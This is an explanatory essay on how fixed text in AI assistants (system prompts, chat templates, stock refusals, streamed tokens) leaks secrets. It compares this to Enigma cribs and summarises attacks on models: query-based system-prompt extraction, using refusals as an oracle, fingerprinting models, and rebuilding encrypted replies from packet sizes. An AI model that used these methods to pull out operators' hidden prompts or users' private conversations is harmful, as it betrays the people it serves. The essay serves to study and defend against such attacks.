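# Predictable text in AI systems: what standard prompts, refusals and formats reveal to an adversary

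## Where fixed text occurs in an AI system, and what counts as a leak

Boilerplate is text that a system repeats in the same or nearly the same words across many uses. AI assistants run on language models, programs that continue a piece of text by predicting what comes next. Boilerplate surrounds almost everything these models read and write, such as the operator's standing instructions, the markers that separate one speaker from another, and the apology an assistant gives when it declines a request. Most of it is harmless, but some helps an adversary, meaning anyone who tries to learn what the operator or the users want to keep private. Routine phrases in German military messages, which codebreakers used as "cribs", helped the Allies read Enigma traffic in the Second World War in much the same way. Repetition can also protect private information, because an observer learns nothing about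 the cause of a reply that is word for word the same whatever caused it. Whether a piece of boilerplate leaks depends on what it varies with, who is observing it, and what that person wants to know.

### One message, from keyboard to reply

Suppose a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into an online shop's chat window. The shop rents its model from an AI company over the internet, and its software adds a good deal of other text around the question before sending it to the model.

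The system prompt comes first. It consists of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The shop's might contain a name for the assistant, the returns policy and some topics to avoid. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the product. It adds that users may not know either exists. Both are usually called the "system prompt". According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with one, which includes facts such as the company's current products. The same text therefore precedes a great many unrelated questions. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search off, and does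 not publish the others.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Since the sequence has no built-in division into speakers, the software adds a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the system, user and assistant messages begin and end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such markers as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure and no linguistic content. The markers are the same in every conversation with a given model but differ between models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly downloadable models, compares two descendants of the same base model. One puts instruction tags around each user message, while the other labels every speaker by role. Either model performs drastically worse when given the wrong markers.

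The question may also have to pass a guardrail, a separate filter or classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one, which it describes in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. The guardrail checks the question, and if the question fails, the customer gets a message that the operator wrote in advance and the service discards the model's work. If the question passes, the guardrail checks the model's answer too, and can replace it with a prepared message or mask the sensitive parts. Operators can also use a default message, which in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Integration* begins "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question". Stock wording like this is a refusal template, whether it comes from a filter or from the model. Models also decline requests on their own because their makers train them to, and according to AWS's *This content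 has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, this behaviour varies between model families and even between versions of one model.

A model writes its answer one token at a time. Most chat products stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is generated, which is why the words appear gradually on the screen. Encryption hides the words as they cross the network, but it does not hide when each packet of data left the server. It also does not hide the packet's size unless someone adds padding, which is meaningless data that stops length or position from revealing content.

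A filter can also interrupt a stream halfway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the shop's software then receives a field marking the reply as a refusal, usually with a policy category and a stock explanation such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, and when an input fails validation, the software gets an error code. Any program that receives the replies can tell these three cases apart. Text also repeats when only the shop's software reads the answer. Developers then typically require a precise output format, as OpenAI points out, so the same field names recur across replies.

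### When an observation leaks

All of these strings repeat, and repetition by itself is no leak. The test comes from cryptography. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out when an intercepted message tells an enemy nothing. The enemy starts with a probability for each possible message M. On seeing the intercepted text E, the enemy updates by Bayes' theorem:

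P(M given E) = P(M) × P(E given M) / P(E)

The new probabilities equal the old ones, whatever the enemy believed beforehand, exactly when P(E given M) = P(E), meaning that the intercepted text is equally likely under every message. Shannon called this perfect secrecy, and his smallest example has only two possible messages, "yes" and "no". Sender and receiver share the result of a coin toss. On heads they write yes as 0 and no as 1, and on tails they do the reverse. An eavesdropper sees 0 half the time and 1 half the time whichever answer was sent, so the intercepted text leaks nothing about the answer, even though the vocabulary is highly predictable.

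Reversing the same condition gives a definition of a leak that works for any secret. An observation leaks information if its probability depends on the secret, and the wording of a reply does not matter. For example, an assistant that declined one request in ten purely at random would leak nothing about its system prompt. But if a bland apology appears only when the prompt contains a certain rule, the apology leaks the rule's presence without mentioning it.

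The size of a leak has a measure too, in bits. Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, gives the uncertainty over a set of possibilities with probabilities p, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) defines leakage as the mutual information between secret X and observation Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

The leak is the observer's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the reply, minus the average uncertainty left afterwards. When the secret completely determines the reply, the leak equals the entropy of the reply, which is easy to calculate by hand in small cases.

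A reply that is always the same has probability 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so it leaks 0 bits. If a refusal occurs in 10% of the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely they are, and an ordinary answer occurs in the rest, the reply leaks 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits on average. A yes/no answer leaks the most, exactly one bit, when it splits the possibilities evenly. Twenty such answers, each independent of the others, separate 2²⁰ possibilities, or 1,048,576. A question that splits the possibilities the same way as an earlier one adds nothing. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, it leaks only about 0.53 bits, and the adversary needs at least 38 answers to collect the same twenty bits.

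These figures are averages, which can mislead. In the 10% case, an ordinary answer carries 0.15 bits and a refusal 3.3. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) reports a similar objection by a researcher named Smith, along with an alternative measure based on how much the observation improves the chance of guessing the secret. Suppose there are ten equally likely system prompts and only one of them triggers the refusal. Before seeing the reply, an adversary guesses the right prompt one time in ten. After seeing it, the adversary guesses right one time in five on average, and every time if the reply is a refusal. Doubling the average success rate counts as one bit on the guessing measure, compared with 0.47 bits on the averaged one.

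The number of bits leaked per reply sets a minimum on the queries an attack needs. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) applies a standard inequality to language models. If each query leaks I bits, identifying one of K equally likely secrets with error probability at most ε takes at least ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I queries. For 2²⁰ possible secrets and a 5% error rate, that is at least 18 queries at one bit each, or 39 at 0.47 bits. The paper's main formula, log(1/ε) / I, is less reliable. It gives an ever larger number of queries as ε shrinks, even though one noise-free answer settles a yes/no question with no error.

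Kaneko and Baldwin tested three kinds of attack on seven models, including extraction of the system prompt. The attacks needed about a thousand queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the service also exposed the model's scores for candidate tokens, and a few dozen when it showed the model's reasoning. The number of queries fell in proportion to the leak only for attackers who adjusted each query to earlier replies. Attackers who paraphrased a prepared set of requests gained little from the extra information. The leak in these experiments is information about whether an attack succeeds, so it does not convert directly into words of a hidden prompt.

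### Three routes from predictable text to a secret

An adversary who knows part of an encoded message can try each possible key and keep only those that produce the expected words. A stock phrase in a known place makes this easier, but the ordinary regularity of a language is often enough. Shannon demonstrated this with a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places, which has 26 possible keys, or 4.7 bits of uncertainty. He enciphered text from a random point in a book. After one intercepted letter, 4.1 bits of uncertainty remained. Three letters left four fairly likely readings, four letters left two, and after five letters only one shift still gave plausible English.

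Predictable text can also give an adversary a yes/no test of a guess about something hidden, which cryptographers call an oracle. The adversary sends an input that should bring one response if the guess is right and another if it is wrong, then checks which comes back. Stock wording suits this well because a short script can recognise it thousands of times without a human reading anything. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes an option to show the same message whether the guardrail blocked the question or the model's answer. If the messages differ, the user can tell which was blocked. Using the same message removes that clue from the wording, but the delay might still reveal it, since the guardrail can only block an answer that the model has already produced. Response time would then be a side channel, which is something observable, other than the content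 itself, that depends on the content.

The remaining route is fingerprinting, which means identifying a model or component from characteristic features of its behaviour. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to role labels, found that families of models implement the same role with entirely different marker sequences. If a marker is visible to a user, it narrows the list of candidate models. Refusal wordings can also narrow the list. The definition of a leak matters here because a sentence that never changes within one model gives zero bits about the conversation but may still identify the model. If there are eight equally likely candidates, each with its own stock refusal, a single refusal gives three bits, which is enough to identify the model.

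### What to assume the adversary knows

Cryptographers have long assumed that an adversary will learn how a system works, and the designer of an AI system can assume the same about its template, filter and stock phrases. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that a system's security must rest only on the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public. The principle comes from six requirements that August Kerckhoffs published in 1883 for military ciphers sent by telegraph. The second was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble, and the third included keys that are easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from these two that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them quickly. Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, and called the assumption "pessimistic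 and hence safe, but in the long run realistic".

It is already realistic to assume that an adversary knows an AI assistant's fixed text. Chat templates come with downloadable models, and AWS and Anthropic publish examples of their stock refusals in public manuals. A system prompt makes a poor key, the part of a system that must stay secret, because it precedes every conversation and the model has to read it in order to follow it. That is one reason OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, advises developers not to rely on a prompt staying hidden. Passwords make much better keys because an operator can store them outside the prompt and change them in minutes.

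### Who is watching

An eavesdropper on the network might be the owner of a café's wifi, an internet provider or a state agency. This adversary sends nothing to the assistant and cannot read the encrypted text, but sees the size and timing of the packets. The target is usually a user's conversation. Shannon assumed an enemy of this type, and conceded in a footnote that even perfect secrecy lets the enemy learn that somebody sent a message. His remedy was a form of padding, in which the sender enciphers and sends a blank when there is nothing to say.

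An ordinary user has nearly the opposite view. They control the questions fully and see the complete text of the replies, but they cannot see anyone else's traffic. As an adversary, this user usually wants information that belongs to the operator, such as the system prompt, the filter's rules or the name of the underlying model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send any query and use earlier replies, including refusals, to refine the next one. The paper excludes side channels and attackers who spread the work over several accounts, so the detection rates it reports for its defence do not cover either.

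The third adversary is another customer on the same servers. AI companies serve many customers from shared machines, and a machine may reuse work from one customer's request when it handles another's. This adversary cannot see other customers' packets or replies, so can only send requests and time the responses, hoping to detect a difference caused by something another customer sent earlier.

The same fixed refusal can therefore reveal different amounts to different people. The user who triggers it learns that a filter blocked the request. The eavesdropper cannot read it, but may be able to recognise it from the packet sizes if no other common reply has the same length. The other customer never sees it, and learns something only if it changes how long the shared machine takes to handle a later request.

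## Enigma: how routine phrases helped recover the daily key

Enigma was the cipher machine that the German armed forces used for most of their secret radio traffic in the Second World War. Anyone with a good receiver could write down the enciphered messages. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, were eavesdroppers who saw a great deal of output but seldom influenced the input. Hut 6 there worked on army and air force messages, and Hut 8 on naval ones. Both depended on cribs, pieces of plain text that a codebreaker knows or guesses to be inside an encrypted message. According to *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a US Navy report, codebreakers worked out more than 95% of the naval keys it covers by analysis, which was possible only because German habits let them guess between four and fourteen letters of a message.

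### The machine and its key

As Copeland explains in *Enigma*, the machine looked like a typewriter with a panel of lettered lamps. When the operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard and then through three rotors, each a wheel containing 26 scrambled wires. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors by another route, through the plugboard again and on to a lamp. The right-hand rotor turned one step with every key press and occasionally moved its neighbour, so pressing O repeatedly might light Q, then M, then P, then W. The plugboard swapped letters in pairs, and its cables stayed in place all day.

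The reflector let the recipient decipher a message by typing the ciphertext into a machine with the same settings, because if O gave Q at some setting, Q gave O. But the current could never return along the path it had come by, so no letter could encipher to itself.

Everyone on a network used the same printed tables, which gave a key for each day of the month. The daily key specified the rotors and their order, the position of the lettered ring on each rotor, and the plugboard connections. Only the rotors' starting position changed from message to message. Ostwald and Weierud (2017), in *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, count 60 ways of arranging three army rotors out of five, 17,576 starting positions and 150,738,274,937,250 ways of connecting ten plugboard cables. They put the total at about 72 bits. Breaking a single message revealed the day's key, which let codebreakers read the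 rest of the network's traffic for that day, often hundreds of messages.

Each known letter in a known position rules out about 25 of every 26 keys, which provides 4.7 bits of information, so a codebreaker needs about 16 such letters to identify one key among 2⁷². *German Naval Ciphers* does a similar calculation for a codebreaker who already knows the rotor order. About 26¹⁴ combinations of starting position and plugboard remain, so identifying the right one takes 14 letters. If the codebreaker also knows the plugboard, four letters are enough.

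In principle, a codebreaker could try every setting without a crib and see which one produced German. No machine of the 1940s could test whether a string of letters made sense, but one could check whether particular letters came out in a particular order, which is the test a crib provides. Modern computers can score how closely a string resembles German, and Ostwald and Weierud use this to break surviving wartime messages without cribs, but they consider isolated messages of fewer than 20 letters practically unbreakable without one.

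### Placing the crib

A codebreaker who expected a phrase, known as a crib, still had to find where it stood in the message. This was much easier because Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself. Using pencil and paper, the codebreaker wrote the crib under the enciphered text and slid it along one place at a time, rejecting any position where the same letter appeared above and below. In a wrong position, each pair of letters has a 25 in 26 chance of differing, so a 20-letter crib passes the check with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 46%, and slightly more than half of the wrong positions are ruled out.

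Pommerening, in *Wehrmacht Enigma and Known Plaintext*, works through a message beginning ULOEB ZMGER FEWML, which should contain "Oberkommando der Wehrmacht" (high command of the armed forces) near the start. With the phrase at the very beginning, its seventh letter, M, falls under an M, so that position is impossible. Of the first twelve positions only one survives, with the phrase starting at the sixth letter. Below, both lines are in groups of five, and the number above each group gives the position of its first letter, counted from the start of the phrase:

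```
Position  1     6     11    16    21
Cipher    ZMGER FEWML KMTAW XTSWV UINZ
Crib      OBERK OMMAN DODER WEHRM ACHT
```

This example is easier than usual. A 24-letter crib fails to rule out a wrong position 39% of the time, so eleven wrong positions would normally leave about four false candidates for the codebreakers to test.

### From crib to menu

The codebreakers at Bletchley then drew the letter pairs as a diagram of links, which they called a menu. In the example, position 7 links E with M, position 9 links M with A, and position 14 links A with E. These links form a loop, E–M–A–E, and loops let the codebreakers test a rotor setting without knowing the plugboard connections.

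At position 7 the machine turned M into E. The current went from M to its partner on the plugboard, through the rotors to E's partner, and across the plugboard to E. (A letter with no cable counts as its own partner.) The codebreaker knew neither partner, but could guess one. If E's partner was Q, for example, the letter that the rotors connected to Q at position 7 had to be M's partner. From M's partner, the rotors at position 9 would give A's partner, and from A's partner, the rotors at position 14 had to lead back to Q. If they led anywhere else, either the guess of Q or the assumed rotor setting was wrong.

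The loop replaces some 150 trillion possible plugboards with 26 guesses about a single letter. With 60 rotor orders and 17,576 starting positions, that makes 27,418,560 combinations to test. A wrong combination passes by chance about once in 26 times, so over a million remain after one loop. But the example contains two more loops through E, one through R, W and M and the other through R, K, D and T. Each divides the number remaining by 26, leaving about 1,560 wrong combinations on average.

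### Testing the settings

The bombe carried out this test electrically. Alan Turing designed it, and Gordon Welchman and the engineer Harold Keen developed it further. It contained many sets of Enigma rotors without plugboards. Operators wired the sets together in the pattern of the menu, and the sets then stepped together through the possible positions. The cables between them had 26 wires, one for each guess about the chosen letter, so the bombe tested all 26 guesses at once and stopped wherever one of them was consistent.

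Welchman's addition, the diagonal board, entered service in September 1940 and greatly reduced the number of false stops. It relied on the plugboard swapping letters in pairs, so if A became B, B had to become A. *German Naval Ciphers* says this pairing helped the Allies unnecessarily, since differently shaped plugs would have removed it at no extra cost.

Each stop was only a candidate, so the operators tested it. *Menus and Cribs*, from The National Museum of Computing, describes how they used a checking machine and rejected the stop if one letter needed two plugboard partners. A correct stop gave the rotor order and some of the plugboard connections, covering at least 11 letters in Pommerening's example. The codebreakers then worked out the remaining connections and the ring settings, and an operator typed the day's messages into a British cipher machine modified to work like an Enigma.

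The codebreakers needed a crib long enough to form loops but short enough that the middle rotor was likely to stay still, because the method assumed that only the right-hand rotor moved. Pommerening's three loops span 14 letters, which gives an even chance that the middle rotor moved within them and spoiled the test. In *Breaking Shark on the Short Weather Signals*, Sale had to try more than 50 starting positions before he could construct a demonstration message with a strong menu, and even that one produced about ten stops for every rotor order.

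### Where the cribs came from

Addresses were the simplest source. German operators typed X for a space, so the many messages that opened with AN ("to") began ANX. Polish codebreakers had exploited this before the war. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's own account, describes Quince, an SS supply key that Hut 6 read almost daily until the end of the war. In the key's last eighteen months, Hut 6 seldom had a routine report to work from, so it relied mainly on opening addresses such as ANX SSX and on regular signatures. This took a great deal of bombe time because nobody could be sure which address or signature a given message contained.

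Weather reports were better, because they were long and followed a pattern. In October 1942 Hut 6 noticed that an SS station in Kraków sent weather messages ending with the times of the next day's sunrise and sunset. The codebreakers looked up the times in the Nautical Almanac, which nearly always agreed with the German figures, and this gave them about 50 letters of usable text on average. Anyone with an almanac could predict the times, although they changed daily and so were not strictly boilerplate.

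Stations with nothing to report also produced cribs, though some of their messages were too short to use. In early 1945 Hut 6 was reading a key codenamed Ibis, used by the units that launched V-2 rockets. Each battery sent an evening list of its launches. On days without launches, the codebreakers could sometimes write out the entire message in advance, and they broke several days' keys that way. But some batteries sent only "heute kein Start" ("no launch today"), and its 14 letters were too little text for a bombe to work on, even when Hut 6 could be sure of every one.

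Once the codebreakers had most of the key, a common word could help them find the rest. German operators spelled out numbers, which made "eins" ("one") very common. Turing had a catalogue made that listed how EINS would be enciphered at each of the 17,576 rotor positions, so that clerks could look for those groups in a message whose starting position they still needed. A random group of four letters matches some entry about one time in 26, so a 200-letter message would produce seven or eight false matches, which the clerks could rule out by deciphering a few more letters.

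The most reliable cribs came from messages that the Germans sent twice. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, explains that some naval units had no Enigma, so headquarters sent them the same text in a weaker hand cipher. Codebreakers who broke the hand cipher then had the entire text of the Enigma message. Hut 6 had the same advantage with a police key called Roulette and recovered the daily keys for twelve days of August 1944. In September the police replaced their old hand cipher with a much better one. Until its colleagues mastered the new cipher, Hut 6 recovered the keys for only two days in September, one in October and none in November.

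Bletchley could also provoke a message. The Royal Air Force sometimes laid mines to supply Hut 8 with cribs, an operation known as "gardening". After sweeping a channel, the Germans had to announce that it was open again, often in both Enigma and the dockyard hand cipher, which Bletchley could read. The British chose the subject and the time, though not the wording. This gave them a small part of a chatbot user's power to send an input and study the reply.

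### The evidence for "Heil Hitler"

There is little evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that every Enigma message ended with "Heil Hitler" and that this was how the codebreakers broke the cipher. Pommerening mentions the phrase as a stereotype of German military messages. *German Naval Ciphers* uses it to explain how a bombe works, but the cribs it lists from actual use are weather reports from the Bay of Biscay, beacon signals from Norway and short words such as "eins" and "von".

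The chapter on SS keys in *The History of Hut 6* does not list "Heil Hitler" among its cribs, although SS traffic is where one would most expect the phrase. The chapter describes messages that began with an address and ended with a signature. Ostwald and Weierud print a 1941 message from an SS tank division that closes with an abbreviation for "divisional commander". "Heil Hitler" also has only ten letters, which provide about 47 bits, and a codebreaker needed 66 even with the rotor order known. The phrase probably occurred in some messages and may have helped to extend a longer crib, but it did not end every message, and none of these accounts mentions a key that codebreakers recovered with it.

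### Filler words and buried addresses

German cipher staff knew that stock phrases were dangerous. To counter this, they mainly used the Wahlwort ("choice word"), an irrelevant word such as "bucket" or "oak tree" that the operator added at the beginning or end of a message. The stock phrase was still there, but the filler shifted it by an unknown distance and changed the message's length. Padding similarly disguises the length of a chatbot's encrypted replies.

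How much this helped depended on how widely the fillers varied in length. If they range from 4 to 14 letters, a phrase that used to open the message has eleven possible starting places. Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, which rules out some of these places. For a 20-letter crib, between five and six remain on average, so the bombe has five or six times as much work. With fillers of 3 to 6 letters, only about two and a half remain.

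The German army adopted Wahlworts, or filler words, in early 1943. Hut 6 soon could no longer reliably break the Russian front's version of Mustard, the key of the air force's radio-interception service. In the Mediterranean, where operators generally used fillers of four to six letters, Hut 6 still found usable cribs for Mustard. The best of them disappeared in July 1943, and by September Hut 6 could no longer break the key. It broke Mustard again in December, when operators sending a new series of short reports on Allied aircraft chose starting positions that were easy to guess. By early 1944 the fillers in the main routine reports were three to six letters long, and at the right time of day they were more likely than not to be GUTEN MORGEN or GUTEN ABEND ("good morning" or "good evening"), split between the two ends of the message. Hut 6 then began using GUTEN to lengthen cribs that were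 too short. Between 8 June and 15 July 1944 it failed to break the key on only two days.

*The History of Hut 6* gives the monthly total of broken keys as 512 in the second half of 1942, 412 in mid-1943 and 945 in the summer of 1944. These totals are not a clean test of the filler's effect, because Bletchley had far more machinery by 1944. Its standard bombes made about 61,000 runs in May 1943 and 119,000 in July 1944. The codebreakers later thought that the Germans might have stopped them by using Wahlworts everywhere in 1940, before Hut 6 had learned what typical messages looked like.

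Moving the predictable text worked better than adding words to it. The police who used Roulette buried addresses and signatures in the middle of the message, and *The History of Hut 6* rates this above Wahlworts. However, a routine report then began with its own title, which could serve as a crib. *German Naval Ciphers* describes a more thorough method used by the Japanese and Dutch. The clerk began writing at a random point on the message form, continued to the end and then carried on from the top. The army messages that Ostwald and Weierud studied averaged 126 letters. A 20-letter phrase has 107 possible positions in a message of that length, and about 50 would remain after ruling out those where a letter would be enciphered as itself. The German navy never adopted the random starting point.

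Filler could also mislead the people it protected. In 1944 the American admiral William Halsey received a message ending in the filler phrase "the world wonders", mistook it for part of the text, and changed his plans.

### Changing the codebook

Bletchley's codebreakers could work out the text of U-boat weather reports, though the reports' brevity seemed to make them hard to guess. A U-boat's operator used a short-signal book to reduce his observations to a few letters, then enciphered those on Enigma. The German weather service combined the reports and broadcast the result in a cipher that Bletchley could read. From the broadcast, the codebreakers inferred what a particular U-boat had observed, then used a captured copy of the book to find which letters its operator must have typed.

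This source disappeared in February 1942. At about the same time, the Atlantic U-boats received machines with a fourth rotor, a new edition of the weather book and a separate key, which Bletchley called Shark. Hut 8 could not read Shark until December, after British sailors had seized the new book from a sinking U-boat. It then found that operators set the fourth rotor to a neutral position for weather reports so that stations with older machines could read them. With the rotor in that position, searching 60 rotor orders took about 17 hours on one bombe instead of 442.

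On 10 March 1943 the German navy replaced the weather book again. Bletchley expected to be shut out for months but was reading the traffic again in nine days. Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* how Hut 8 switched to the 22-letter signals that U-boats sent on sighting a convoy. These gave the convoy's position, course and speed, which the Allies knew, and Hut 8 already had the codebook. Erskine reports that Hut 8 broke Shark on 90 of the 112 days to the end of June. The new weather book had removed one source of cribs, but other predictable messages could still be used to recover the key.

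A stronger machine offered more lasting protection. Late in the war, some German networks fitted a reflector that operators could rewire, which Bletchley called Reflector D. A crib helped little if the bombe's wiring did not match the reflector's. When Mustard split in two in December 1944, Hut 6 regarded the western half, which used Reflector D throughout, as unbreakable. The designers of the American KL-7 of the 1950s intended it to withstand even an enemy who had both the plain and the enciphered text, so operators on large networks could type messages as written, without paraphrasing them or moving the opening.

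### The three conditions of a crib attack

A crib attack needs text the codebreaker knows in advance, an observed output that depends on a secret, and the use of that same secret for many messages. The attack fails if any of these is missing. It can also fail when all three are present, as the designers of the KL-7 cipher machine intended.

By August 1940 Hut 8 had all eight naval rotors, and it soon had improved bombes, but it could rarely guess what a naval message contained. Erskine writes, "Without cribs, the bombes were useless." Captured keys let Hut 8 read the traffic of June and July 1941, and it learned enough from those messages to break the main naval key by analysis from August. Each success then gave it more examples of phrases to expect in later messages.

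An SS key called Orange illustrates the other two conditions. In 1942 several stations sent Berlin a short report each morning on the number of prisoners in concentration camps, using a simple code for the figures. The SS took each day's code from the first five plugboard pairs of Orange, so whoever broke the code also had half of the Enigma plugboard. Hut 6 read Orange on an average of 19 days a month from May 1942 to January 1943. The SS then moved the reports from radio to landlines, which Britain could not intercept, and the average for February to August 1943 fell to seven.

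One-time tape avoids reusing a key. Sender and recipient hold identical tapes of random characters and use each stretch once, so a correct crib reveals only the stretch that enciphered it and doesn't help decrypt any other message. The British and Americans used such tapes for their most sensitive traffic, but each pair of stations needed its own enormous supply, so large networks continued to share a key.

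## Encrypted chats: recovering replies from packet sizes

In 2024, researchers reconstructed some AI assistant replies using only the sizes of the encrypted packets, which an eavesdropper can see. They did best on opening sentences, where assistants repeat themselves most. The encryption itself is far stronger than Enigma. A wartime crib attack would fail against it, because knowing half of a reply word for word brings an eavesdropper no closer to finding the key.

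### From packet sizes to token lengths

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, turns text into scrambled data of the same length plus a fixed overhead. If a chatbot streams its reply one token at a time, an observer can therefore learn the length of every token, rather than just the total length, as with a page sent all at once.

Cloudflare hosts AI models and relays traffic to other companies' models. In *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, it asked a model about Portugal and recorded the packets. A 95-byte packet carried "Port", and the next, at 93 bytes, carried "ug". Subtracting 91 bytes of overhead from each leaves 4 and 2, the number of letters in each token. Other services, including ChatGPT in early 2024, sent the entire reply so far with every new token, so an eavesdropper finds the new token's length by subtracting the size of each message from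 the size of the next.

Suppose an assistant replies "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." Under one plausible split into tokens, the lengths are as follows, with an underscore for a space, which counts as a character:

```
Token    I   'm   _sorry   ,   _but   _I   _can   't   _assist   _with   _that   _request   .
Length   1   2    6        1   4      2    4      2    7         5       5       8          1
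```

The eavesdropper sees only the bottom row, but anyone can get the same refusal from the same assistant, note its token lengths and watch for them in other people's traffic. Even if each length gave only two bits of information, independently of the others, 13 lengths would distinguish about 67 million possibilities. Real token lengths are not independent, so this is a rough guide, but an accidental match is unlikely. An eavesdropper who finds a match learns that the assistant refused a request, but not what the user asked for.

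Sentences that the eavesdropper has never seen are much harder to recover. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where one missing noun has four letters and the other has five. At least 880 English nouns fit one gap and 905 fit the other, which makes nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences. An attacker needs a way to tell which of them an assistant would write.

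### Training a model on the target's own replies

Weiss and colleagues used language models to recover replies from packet sizes. Their attack began by finding the reply in the traffic, and fixed text helped with this step. ChatGPT opened each reply with a block of 4,200 bytes, and the message size jumped by 71 bytes at the end, so an eavesdropper could tell where the reply started and stopped.

The attack then divided the sequence of lengths into rough sentences. Most words carry a leading space, so a token of length 1 is nearly always a punctuation mark. (The "I" that opens the refusal above is an exception, because no space precedes it.) The attack cut the sequence at every token of length 1 and joined any piece of fewer than ten tokens to the next one.

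Two versions of T5, an openly available model that handles translation well, then translated the lengths into English. One handled only opening segments, while the other handled all later segments and also received the previous reconstructed segment as context. Weiss and colleagues used a separate model for openings because assistants start their replies in a limited number of ways, such as "Sure, I can provide information on". Each model produced several candidates for a segment, and the attack kept the one the model assigned the highest probability.

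The training data came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. Weiss and colleagues took the first reply to each of about 570,000 general enquiries and set aside 10,000 replies for testing. An attacker without such a collection could build one by using the assistant as an ordinary customer.

They call their method a known-plaintext attack, the cryptographers' term for an attack that uses messages whose plain text the attacker already has. Hut 6 also learned from old Enigma messages what a given station usually wrote, but here there is no daily key to find, so recovering one conversation does not unlock the next. Cloudflare also points out that the attacker cannot check a reconstruction against the real text. The attacker can use the model's confidence as a rough guide, but a fluent wrong sentence can look just like a right one.

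### What the attack recovered

Weiss and colleagues scored each reconstruction by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, on which identical texts score 1. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success because, in a survey of 100 people, most thought that reconstructions scoring above about 0.5 captured the content or topic of the original.

By this standard, the attack recovered the topic of 52.7% of first segments and 38% of whole replies. It closely reconstructed, with a score above 0.9, 27% of first segments and 9% of whole replies. It reproduced about 13% of first segments and about 1% of whole replies exactly. The paper's abstract says the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of responses, but in the detailed results that figure applies to first segments.

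The threshold for success is also low. One reply began "Yes, certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity", and the attack reproduced the sentence but replaced "mental focus and productivity" with "weight loss and inflammation". It scored 0.53, which counted as a success. In another reply, the attack changed alcohol's harmful effect on "liver function" to one on "sleep patterns" and scored 0.66. An eavesdropper would have learned that somebody asked about alcohol but would have been wrong about the medical complaint. In both cases the model recovered the predictable wording but got the details that a user would most want to keep private wrong.

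Real network traffic was less regular than the test data. When OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers sent tokens one at a time, the attack succeeded on 38% of first segments from ChatGPT in a browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. At busy times the servers sometimes sent several tokens together, and the rates fell to 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Copilot. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, always sent tokens in pairs, and the attack succeeded only 18% of the time there.

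### How much the stock phrases helped

Weiss and colleagues also trained a version of the attack on C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages, instead of GPT-4's replies. It succeeded on 5% of first segments. The difference between 5% and 52.7% does not measure only the value of knowing an assistant's stock phrases, because the two training sets differ in other ways too. From GPT-4's replies in UltraChat, the attacker also learns which subjects come up in UltraChat. Weiss and colleagues removed test prompts that closely matched a training prompt, but other questions on the same subjects remained. Web pages also include a great deal of text that is nothing like an answer to a question.

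In another experiment, they had GPT-4 write prompts on topics that UltraChat did not cover and ran the attack on its replies. The success rate fell from 53% to 28%. The attacker's model could predict GPT-4's habits of phrasing as well as before, so most of this drop probably comes from the unfamiliar subjects.

The remaining 28% is still more than five times what web text achieved, which suggests that knowing how an assistant writes helps the attacker. The comparison is imperfect, because the model trained on web text was tested on the original questions and not the unfamiliar ones. It also does not separate the effect of stock phrases from that of a general explanatory style. A better test would keep the topics fixed and change the assistant, or score only the words that follow a stock opening. The Copilot results come close to the first of these tests, since the attacker had trained only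 on GPT-4's replies. But Copilot itself ran on GPT-4, so the results show little about assistants from other companies.

The gap between the scores for first segments and whole replies is similarly hard to interpret. Weiss and colleagues attribute it to the common phrases in openings, which is plausible, especially since the model for openings had no earlier text to use. But a mistake in the opening also leads to errors in the next segment, which would lower the score for whole replies even if every sentence were equally predictable.

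They list four kinds of text that their model recovered particularly well:

- warnings about the reply's reliability, such as "As an AI language model, I do not have access to current data";
- templates for a type of request, such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for";
- names and phrases with a distinctive sequence of lengths, such as "Yellowstone National Park";
- the layout of lists, where a colon, a blank line and the number 1 give the lengths 3, 1, 1.

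Only some of this is boilerplate. "Yellowstone National Park" is easy to recognise whoever writes it.

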